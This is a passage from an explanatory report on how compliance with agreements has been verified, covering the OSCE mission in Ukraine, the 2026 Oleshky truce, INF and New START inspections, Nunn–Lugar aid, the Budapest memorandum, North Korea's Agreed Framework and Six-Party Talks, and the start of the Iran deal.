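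### The end of the mission and plans for another

Shelling rose sharply in the week before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. President Vladimir Putin had already recognised the two separatist republics and declared that the Minsk agreements no longer existed. The OSCE evacuated its international staff. Security and Human Rights Monitor's *OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* records that on 31 March Russia blocked the mandate's annual renewal, which required its consent. The OSCE announced in April that it would close the mission. Separatist authorities had detained several of the mission's Ukrainian employees, and a court in Luhansk sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison that September.

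Plans for a new ceasefire are meant to avoid some of these weaknesses. Under a 20-point draft that President Volodymyr Zelensky made public in December 2025, a council chaired by President Trump would have supervised the settlement, with sanctions for violations. In January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing, a group of Ukraine's supporters, endorsed a US-led monitoring system. A special commission would decide who was responsible for a breach and how to respond, a power the OSCE mission never had.

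None of this was in force by the end of November 2026. *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Washington was preparing a package that included a ceasefire along the front line and security guarantees. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that Zelensky was ready to stop at the current positions, but that Russia was still demanding territory and opposing European forces in Ukraine.

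The two sides agreed to a local truce from 27 October to 1 November 2026 at Oleshky, a town across the Dnipro river from Kherson, which let almost 800 people leave. One person from each side was responsible for checking compliance, and at the end both sides confirmed that there had been no violation. The next day, Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia had used the pause to rotate troops, fortify its positions and bring up ammunition. Boserup's *Two Monitors Watched Oleshky for Six Days and Found Nothing Wrong* points out that both statements could be true, because firing was the only thing the truce clearly banned. Wahidullah Noorzai, a writer on military strategy whom Boserup consulted, would give every restriction an observable sign, a deadline for checking it and a penalty agreed in advance. He would allow six hours for a first assessment of a serious incident and, where the evidence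 permits, 24 hours for a formal finding.

Ukrainian, Russian and American officers have also drafted detailed procedures for monitoring a general ceasefire. Davyd Arakhamia, a Ukrainian negotiator, said in November that they did this about six months earlier at talks in Abu Dhabi. According to UNN's *Ukraine, the US and Russia have developed a ceasefire mechanism*, the Oleshky operation used parts of the plan, including drones from both sides, but was too rushed to test all of it. Arakhamia described procedures for watching the line and recording incidents but mentioned no penalties. Ukraine wants to try the full plan during the next humanitarian truce.

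## The Soviet and Russian arsenals: inspection by the rival and payment for dismantling

At Oleshky, Russia and Ukraine checked each other's compliance for six days without an outside monitor. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's nuclear missiles in 1988, also with no third party to judge compliance, and American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases, with one gap, until 2020. After 1991 the United States also paid to dismantle much of the former Soviet arsenal, and it helped broker and finance the deal in which Ukraine gave up the warheads on its soil.

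### Counting missiles under the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because one missile seen anywhere after the deadline proves a violation.

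Verification began with each government telling the other how many missiles and launchers it had, what they looked like and where it kept them. In July and August 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites to count the weapons, and they then watched crews destroy them. Crews destroyed most of the missiles by exploding them unarmed and burning their stages, or by cutting the missiles in half, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Until 2001 inspectors could return to the sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and ten times a year by the end. Each government could remove and keep its nuclear warheads.

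Lists could not reveal hidden missiles, a problem the UN later had with the FMLN's weapons, so the treaty also let each side watch a factory gate. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of this work, describes how up to 30 American inspectors could live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. The Americans measured large vehicles as they left, and later X-rayed missiles inside their canisters. In March 1990 the plant shipped three missiles before the two governments had agreed on how to use the X-ray machine, which caused a diplomatic dispute.

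Satellites covered the rest of the country, and the treaty forbade either side from interfering with them. During the treaty's first three years, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles out within six hours, so that satellites could photograph them.

Other countries had a say only as hosts. Many of the missiles were based in allied states such as West Germany and Czechoslovakia, and according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty* the inspectors needed those states' consent to enter. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed complaints in a joint commission, where neither could outvote the other.

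### The missile that ended the treaty

When the INF inspections ended in 2001, an American team stayed at Votkinsk under a different treaty (Arms Control Association, *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). Russia could have stationed a team in the United States under the same treaty but did not. After the Americans left Votkinsk in 2009, the United States could rely only on its own intelligence to determine whether Russia was building banned missiles.

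The United States raised concerns from at least 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the evidence in 2018. Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile ground launcher to shorter distances. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

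Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed and later put its range at 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the INF Treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a 9M729 canister and launcher, but the Americans stayed away because a static display would not show how far the missile could fly. The treaty's joint commission had met twice about the dispute without settling it.

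In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty and its two successors for long-range weapons. All known attempts at serious violations were caught, though this record cannot include undetected cheating. The United States detected the 9M729 through intelligence rather than inspection, and the harder problem was how to respond, the question Iklé had raised.

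For five years the United States tried talks, restricted exports to two Russian companies and began work on a missile of its own. NATO endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This fits Iklé's idea of restoration, since the United States recovered its freedom to build such missiles and Russia kept the 9M729. American officials also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to Russian cheating, because China had many missiles of this range and had never joined the treaty.

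Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying such missiles. Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium* points out that nobody had the right to check whether Russia was complying. Russia dropped the moratorium in August 2025.

### Ten missiles a year

The two countries applied similar methods to their long-range weapons under START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, and New START, which took effect in February 2011. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads each missile carried. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

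Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places holding only non-deployed ones. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

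If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten and lied about it, a year's ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have had roughly a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If it had overloaded only one in a hundred, the chance would have been just under 10 per cent in a year and about 40 per cent over five. The inspections were therefore much better at deterring a large build-up than a handful of extra warheads, which would have mattered far less militarily.

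The inspectors could also compare what they saw with other records. The two sides exchanged data twice a year and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to look for it by satellite. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

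The United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. American officials replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (2022).

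In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and France and Britain to join arms control talks. According to Avi Kirpekar of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia also argued that inspections could help Ukraine attack the bases the inspectors visited. Ukrainian drones had struck one of Russia's bomber bases the previous December, so this concern had some basis, although the United States could locate an airfield without an inspection.

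The United States responded by withholding its own data and most notifications from Russia and barring Russian inspectors. Russia still promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above those limits in 2024. It added that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but that the U.S. government could not tell without declarations and inspections.

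### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding cap on their long-range nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but gave no formal reply, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new one. Six days later, Russian officials said that they would observe the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

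During the suspension, the U.S. State Department (2023) said the United States was still notifying Russia of missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major exercises under a 1989 one. These notifications help prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack, but they provide little information about the number of warheads.

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers but cannot readily show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Adding warheads to existing missiles is one of the quicker ways for either country to expand its arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and that both countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if fully loaded. Loading them would take considerable time and movement, some of which the other side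 would notice. The federation suggests a future agreement under which states help each other's satellites count launchers, much as the Soviet Union once opened its shelter roofs.

Each country's restraint now depends on what it expects of the other. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if Washington started a race. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in October 2026 that the two countries had no bilateral dialogue on the subject. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'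 from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

### How often rivals inspect each other

Two states that agree to inspections nearly always do the inspecting themselves. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements, using a database at Uppsala University. The parties' own inspectors carried out 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements. In multilateral agreements, the parties carried out 53 per cent of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty 26 per cent, and an existing outside body 21 per cent. Such bodies conducted nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which a party can request at short notice when it suspects a particular site.

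These figures are counts of mechanisms, and the average agreement has more than three, so a treaty like the INF, with separate inspections to count missiles, confirm their destruction and monitor factory gates, can weigh more heavily than a simpler one. The 61 bilateral mechanisms may largely reflect the practices of Washington and Moscow. They are weak evidence about what other pairs of rivals would accept, and weak support for the international AI inspectorate that Chennery and colleagues eventually want.

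*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), which also uses data from the same university, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight: independent verification, self-reporting, consultation or none. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. There were 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

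The definition of the top level requires checking by an independent body with rights of access, but the examples include the INF Treaty and START, whose inspectors worked for the rival government. They also include the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which relied on satellites and had no inspectors. This mismatch affects the 40 per cent figure less, but that figure can still mislead because states may spy on each other's compliance whether or not a treaty mentions it. Both teams worked at a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and their results are short institute posts rather than peer-reviewed papers. The broad pattern is believable, but the exact percentages need checking against the treaties.

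### Paying a former enemy to disarm

The Soviet Union had some 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory as it collapsed in late 1991. The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying the weapons. The programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, grew to cover chemical and biological weapons and ran in Russia for two decades.

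Congress made the aid conditional on the president certifying each year that the recipient was committed to six things: investing its own money in dismantling, avoiding excessive military modernisation, not reusing material from destroyed warheads in new ones, helping the United States verify the destruction, keeping its arms control agreements, and respecting human rights. Being "committed" to these was an easy standard to meet, and for a decade presidents mostly found that Russia met it.

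The Bush administration declined to certify Russia in 2002 because of doubts about its chemical and biological weapons. New projects stopped for months, until Congress allowed a waiver. Congress had also delayed a plant at Shchuchye for destroying nerve-gas shells, some small enough to carry in a briefcase. In both cases the penalty fell partly on the United States, which wanted the weapons gone at least as much as Russia did. Unlike the donor in the Samaritan's dilemma, Washington had a selfish reason to keep paying. Congress repealed the certification rules in 2007.

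The Pentagon protected its money better by controlling how it was spent. It supplied equipment and hired contractors instead of handing over cash, and its agreements let American officials examine the equipment where Russia was using it. These audits could confirm that a crane was being used to cut up missiles, but not that Russia would keep a promise. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on facilities to dispose of liquid rocket fuel at Krasnoyarsk, and in 2002 Russia disclosed that it had used the fuel for space launches. The agreement had never firmly required Russia to deliver the fuel.

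By the time Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, the programme had helped destroy about 900 land-based long-range missiles, some 500 silos, 155 bombers and more than 30 missile submarines across the former Soviet Union. Its reports also listed over 7,600 "deactivated" warheads, meaning that crews had taken them off their missiles or bombers. Russia dismantled warheads out of the Americans' sight and may have kept some of the deactivated ones.

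Russia had to cut its forces under START anyway, so not every missile on that list can be credited to the programme. But Russia was nearly bankrupt in the 1990s, and dismantling submarines is expensive and dangerous. The money was closer to the help that proponents of the management view recommend than to a reward for good behaviour.

### What Ukraine got for its warheads

When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined, though Moscow held the launch codes. In 1992 Ukraine promised to become a non-nuclear state, but many members of its parliament wanted payment and protection first. The country was also very poor. Prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993, and its nuclear power stations, which supplied around a third of its electricity, depended on Russian fuel.

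Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed a three-way deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Over the next ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost, to be deducted from what it owed Russia under a separate uranium purchase. In private letters, the presidents set June 1996 as the date for removing the last warhead, and Russia agreed to forgive some of Ukraine's energy debts.

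The first train, carrying 60 warheads, left Ukraine for Russia in March 1994. That month Clinton raised planned American aid to Ukraine to $700 million, half of it for dismantling weapons under Nunn–Lugar and half for the economy. Ukraine and Russia could each see whether the other's shipments were arriving, and could delay their own if they stopped. Russia was short of money too, and might have had trouble supplying the fuel without the American advance.

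Ukraine's parliament also wanted security commitments, and in November 1994 it approved joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty on condition that Ukraine received them. On 5 December, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments.

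| Benefit | When it came | What Ukraine could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | In batches during 1994, alongside the warheads | Stop sending warheads |
| American dismantling aid | Over several years, as projects went ahead | Slow the destruction of silos and missiles |
| Security assurances | In full on signing, but meant to last indefinitely | Ask for consultations |

The last warheads left Ukraine on 1 June 1996. Russia still had to keep its promise every year, but Ukraine no longer had anything comparable to withhold if Russia broke it. This was the commitment problem that Walter described in civil wars. The memorandum provided for no monitor and no penalty, and Russia could veto action by the Security Council.

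After Russian troops seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. The sanctions that followed were a new political decision that the memorandum did not require.

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because Russia might one day attack and the West would not defend it. His warning proved correct, but that does not show that keeping the weapons would have worked. Ukraine would have had to gain control of them and build an industry to maintain them, while losing the Western aid it needed. Russia might also have attacked before Ukraine had a usable arsenal.

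A stronger bargain might have specified in advance which sanctions or arms deliveries would follow an attack. American officials deliberately avoided such commitments and insisted on the word "assurances", because "guarantees" would have implied the kind of military commitment the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukraine accepted the weaker term.

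## North Korea, 1994–2008: fuel and reactors in return for a freeze

In October 1994, nine months after the deal over Ukraine's warheads, the United States agreed to a similar deal with North Korea. North Korea would stop running the reactor and reprocessing plant that could give it plutonium for bombs, in return for yearly fuel oil and, eventually, two modern nuclear reactors. Unlike Ukraine, which sent its warheads abroad as its fuel arrived, North Korea kept its nuclear material at home, behind seals it could cut at any time.

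### Plutonium that did not match its waste

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the UN, runs the inspections known as safeguards. A state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it goes into bombs. They measure the material, put seals on containers and equipment to reveal tampering, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. They have to establish that the declaration is correct and complete.

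North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but made its first declaration only in May 1992. GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), an audit for the US Congress, cites unverified accounts that it declared about 90 grams of plutonium. North Korea said the plutonium came from one reprocessing run in 1990. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from the waste, and both carry traces of how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Plutonium also decays slowly into americium, which helps to date the separation. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium and waste samples did not match each other or the history North Korea had given. The inspectors concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989, but could not tell whether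 the undeclared plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to take samples at two suspected waste sites in the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, north of the capital. At one, officials had seen only the above-ground storey of a building that turned out to have a level underground. North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. In February 1993 the IAEA invoked its right to a special inspection, which covers places outside routine inspections. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the agency's board reported it to the Security Council for non-compliance.

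North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the decision in June. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods without setting any aside for the inspectors, which destroyed much of the evidence about its past plutonium production. Former US president Jimmy Carter's visit in June 1994 made a settlement possible.

### What fell due, and when

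The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. The freeze covered five facilities: a 5-megawatt reactor, the reprocessing plant, a fuel factory, and two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. North Korea also had to store its used fuel without reprocessing it.

| Stage | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month | Freeze the five facilities and admit monitors | – |
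| To October 1995 | Keep the freeze | 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil |
| Each later year, until the first new reactor is finished | Keep the freeze | 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil |
| First reactor's main buildings and turbine ready | Let the IAEA verify the 1992 declaration in full | Deliver the key nuclear parts afterwards |
| First reactor finished (target: 2003) | Start dismantling the frozen facilities | End the oil deliveries |
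| Second reactor finished | Finish dismantling | – |

The new reactors were to be light-water reactors, which can also make plutonium but need enriched uranium fuel that North Korea would have had to import. Negotiators chose heavy oil because it is useful in power stations and yields little petrol or diesel for an army. They set the yearly amount at what the Sonbong power station could burn at full capacity, although the station was running at about 40 per cent.

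Full inspections came late in the sequence because North Korea would not sign otherwise. Opponents said in 1994 that this rewarded a government for breaking its treaty obligations. American officials replied that if North Korea later refused the inspectors, it would have only the "empty shells" of two reactors. Each side would therefore still have something to withhold when the inspections came due. But during the delay, evidence was being lost as the short-lived radioactive traces in the old fuel rods decayed, and from 1995 the IAEA warned that it might lose the chance to verify the declaration at all.

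President Clinton promised in his *Letter of Assurances* (1994) to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil, but Congress controlled the budget. The Senate never voted on the Framework because it was not a treaty, and Clinton's Republican opponents won control of both houses of Congress within three weeks of its signing.

### Monitoring the freeze

IAEA inspectors confirmed in November 1994 that the three working facilities had shut down and that construction of the two reactors had stopped. They stayed at Yongbyon continuously for eight years. They checked seals and cameras, visited unsealed areas on 20 minutes' to an hour's notice, and compared new photographs of the unfinished reactors with old ones. GAO reported in 1998 that the IAEA was confident the freeze was holding at all five facilities.

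The inspectors were less sure of some details. North Korea would not let them install instruments on the tanks of liquid waste, whose contents could have shown how much plutonium it had made. It also insisted on running part of the reprocessing plant briefly each month so that the equipment would still work if the agreement collapsed. The inspectors watched these runs but could not rule out others.

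The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records 17 rounds of technical talks with no progress on the main issues. In September 2000 the agency estimated that full verification would take three to four years. Under the later construction schedule, the first key nuclear parts were due in mid-2005, so verification had to start by mid-2002 at the latest. North Korea would not discuss a programme for this work.

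### What KEDO delivered

The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to supply the oil and build the reactors. By the end of 2001 it had received $1.38 billion, including $605 million from South Korea, $311 million from the United States, $293 million from Japan and $82 million from the European Atomic Energy Community, according to KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002). Most of the South Korean and Japanese money was loans for the reactors, while the Americans paid mainly for oil.

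KEDO often delivered the oil late. GAO's *Status of Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea* (1999) shows that KEDO did not finish the deliveries due by October 1997 until January 1998, or those due by October 1998 until February 1999. It delivered nothing in some months and 103,500 tons in October 1996, more than the ports could easily unload. The total shortfall was small, though. North Korea was entitled to 3.15 million tons by October 2001, and KEDO had delivered about 3.10 million by the end of that year.

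The reactors were much further behind. KEDO broke ground at Kumho, on the east coast, in August 1997, and its main construction contract took effect only in February 2000. Workers began digging the foundations in September 2001 and poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing. North Korea caused some of the delay. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over their contract terms, and the builders eventually brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan.

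### Late money and secret centrifuges

In 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*, and North Korea had begun maintenance work at its reprocessing plant in response to late oil deliveries. Diamond (1998), in *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon*, reports that North Korea also stopped American technicians from packing the old fuel rods for storage and threatened to reopen the frozen facilities. Its other complaints were about the reactors and about American sanctions that Washington had promised to ease.

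That August, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. American intelligence also suspected a nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. According to the Arms Control Association, some members of Congress threatened to stop funding the oil shipments over both issues. American inspectors visited the mountain in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. North Korea had nearly lost its oil partly because of a false alarm, and the missile launch, though threatening, did not violate the Framework.

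North Korea was meanwhile breaking its promises outside the IAEA's monitoring, by pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb that needs no reactor. Enrichment uses spinning centrifuges to concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb, and the centrifuges fit inside an ordinary industrial building. The Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned it. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied North Korea with centrifuges. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf put the number at nearly two dozen. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether it bought them because the Americans were slow to deliver the promised fuel and reactors or would have done so anyway.

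### Three months to collapse

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, confronted officials in Pyongyang about uranium enrichment. The Americans said the officials had admitted to a weapons programme, which North Korea later denied. On 14 November KEDO's board suspended oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. It also began what Brookings (2006) calls an "invisible slowdown" of the reactor work to put pressure on North Korea.

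On 12 December North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it was ending the freeze because the oil shipments had stopped. Ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. It announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect on 11 January 2003. By the end of 2003 it had restarted the small reactor and said it had reprocessed all 8,000 of the old fuel rods.

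The suspension of oil deliveries was slow to hurt North Korea, which needed only days to remove the monitors. At the end of 2001 the country had about 296,000 tons of KEDO's oil in storage, nearly eight months' supply at that year's rate of use. If its stocks were similar a year later, its power stations could have run into the summer of 2003 without another delivery. The suspension also ended the only inspections anyone was carrying out in the country.

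KEDO halted construction in late 2003 and ended the project on 31 May 2006, blaming North Korea's failure to take the required steps. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

### A freeze thrown away, or a cheat on the payroll?

Defenders of the Framework point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that the small reactor could produce about 6 kilograms a year. Running steadily for the eight years of the freeze, it would have made about 48 kilograms, enough for six bombs at the IAEA's standard figure of 8 kilograms each. The freeze also kept North Korea from separating the plutonium in the 8,000 rods, usually estimated at 25 to 30 kilograms.

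The much larger estimates depend on the two unfinished reactors, which the CIA thought could together make about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. The US defence secretary testified in 1995 that North Korea had been due to finish one that year and the other in 1996. If those dates were right, the freeze had prevented the production of more than a thousand kilograms by 2002. But North Korea told the IAEA that it had made only half the graphite blocks for the 50-megawatt reactor and none for the 200-megawatt one. Either it was hiding blocks or the reactors were years from completion, so the smaller estimates are safer to use. North Korea never finished either reactor, even after the freeze ended, which makes this a lasting benefit of the agreement.

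Critics held that the United States was supporting a government that was still arming. At a 1999 House hearing, published as *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, one speaker complained that American aid fed one in three North Koreans while the country's missiles gained range, and said that North Korea had diverted at least $11 million of fuel aid. The State Department had acknowledged some evidence that perhaps 5 per cent of the oil had gone to unauthorised uses. Five per cent of the $222 million spent by then is $11 million, so the two figures may well be the same estimate. Diversion on this scale matters far less than enrichment, though KEDO's meters at the power stations often failed and nobody measured the oil in storage or in transit.

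The Congressional Research Service (2002) adds that American intelligence judged that North Korea had probably already made at least one weapon. The Framework had let North Korea postpone explaining the plutonium that might have gone into such a weapon.

North Korea did have an enrichment programme. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a new plant at Yongbyon that it said had about 2,000 centrifuges. It is less clear how far the programme had advanced by 2002. The CIA thought that year that a plant might be working by the middle of the decade, but in 2007 an American intelligence official told senators that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the programme still existed.

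Hecker has argued that the Bush administration gave up a working limit on plutonium to confront a uranium threat that was still years away. North Korea's first nuclear test used plutonium, which supports his argument. But continuing the oil shipments on the old terms would have rewarded North Korea while it built centrifuges. Washington could have continued them for a fixed period and made later shipments depend on access to the enrichment sites. It is doubtful that North Korea would have agreed, because by then it had kept the IAEA out of the two waste sites for ten years.

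### Smaller steps in the Six-Party Talks

In August 2003 China began hosting talks with North Korea, South Korea, Japan, Russia and the United States. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons in return for economic aid and security assurances, and the six governments agreed to proceed by "action for action". Under this approach, each side takes a limited step and waits for the other to match it, so neither loses much if the other stops.

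The talks stalled almost at once. The US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea stayed away for over a year, during which it carried out its nuclear test. The six then agreed on two sets of steps in 2007.

| Agreement | North Korea's steps | The others' steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007, within 60 days | Shut and seal Yongbyon, readmit the IAEA | 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil | Done in July, after North Korea got its $25 million back |
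| October 2007, by the end of the year | Disable three plants and declare all nuclear programmes | Up to 950,000 more tons of oil, or other aid of equal value; the United States to begin taking North Korea off its terrorism list | Most of the disabling done; declaration six months late; about three-quarters of the aid delivered |

Disabling meant removing or cutting equipment so that a restart would take up to a year. This corrected a weakness of the 1994 freeze, under which North Korea could reopen everything almost immediately. In June 2008 North Korea also blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras, but the loss of the tower was fairly easy to work around.

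North Korea's declaration that month reportedly listed a little under 40 kilograms of plutonium and did not account for enrichment. The United States wanted to agree on a method for checking the declaration before it removed North Korea from the terrorism list. North Korea objected that the October agreement had not made this a condition, and it stopped disabling the plants in August. In September, the IAEA removed its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request.

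The United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 11 October 2008, after its negotiator returned from Pyongyang believing he had an agreement on sampling, part of which was only oral. North Korea said it had accepted visits to declared sites, document reviews and interviews, but not sampling. Samples of soil and waste could have shown how much plutonium it had made, as they could have in 1992. Talks in Beijing that December ended without a written agreement, and by then the United States had already given North Korea the reward it wanted most.

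Dividing the exchange into small steps had produced a shutdown and a year of useful work, but it left the hardest disclosure until last, when neither side had a small step left to offer. Having five governments supplying the incentives also complicated matters. Japan withheld its share of the oil because North Korea had not accounted for Japanese citizens it had abducted. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, has pointed out that any step-by-step approach would require the IAEA and the other governments to accept leaving some nuclear material unverified for a time.

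### After the inspectors left

North Korea launched another long-range rocket in April 2009. When the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA, and the last inspectors at Yongbyon left on 16 April. North Korea tested a second nuclear device in May and has tested four more since.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. The IAEA, still without access that year, was relying largely on satellite images. They showed a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near the capital, but they could not show how many centrifuges were running inside. Outsiders also lost a source of information on sanctions in March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had tracked violations. The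 United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team that October.

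## Iran since 2015: inspections in return for sanctions relief

The 1994 agreement with North Korea froze its plutonium plants but gave inspectors no way to look for uranium enrichment. Enrichment was the main subject of the deal that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and unusually close inspection in return for relief from sanctions that had cut its crude oil exports by about half. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016. In May 2018 the United States ended its sanctions relief, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

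### Limits with different end dates

About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Enrichment removes the heavier atoms. At 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power-station fuel, about 184 heavier atoms remain for every seven of uranium-235. At 20 per cent, 28 remain, at 60 per cent fewer than five, and at 90 per cent, which is weapons grade, fewer than one. Most of the enrichment work is done long before uranium reaches weapons grade, so the deal limited the size of the stockpile as well as the level of enrichment.

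The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal and contains its text, sets out the main restrictions. The periods below run from January 2016.

| Subject | What Iran accepted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
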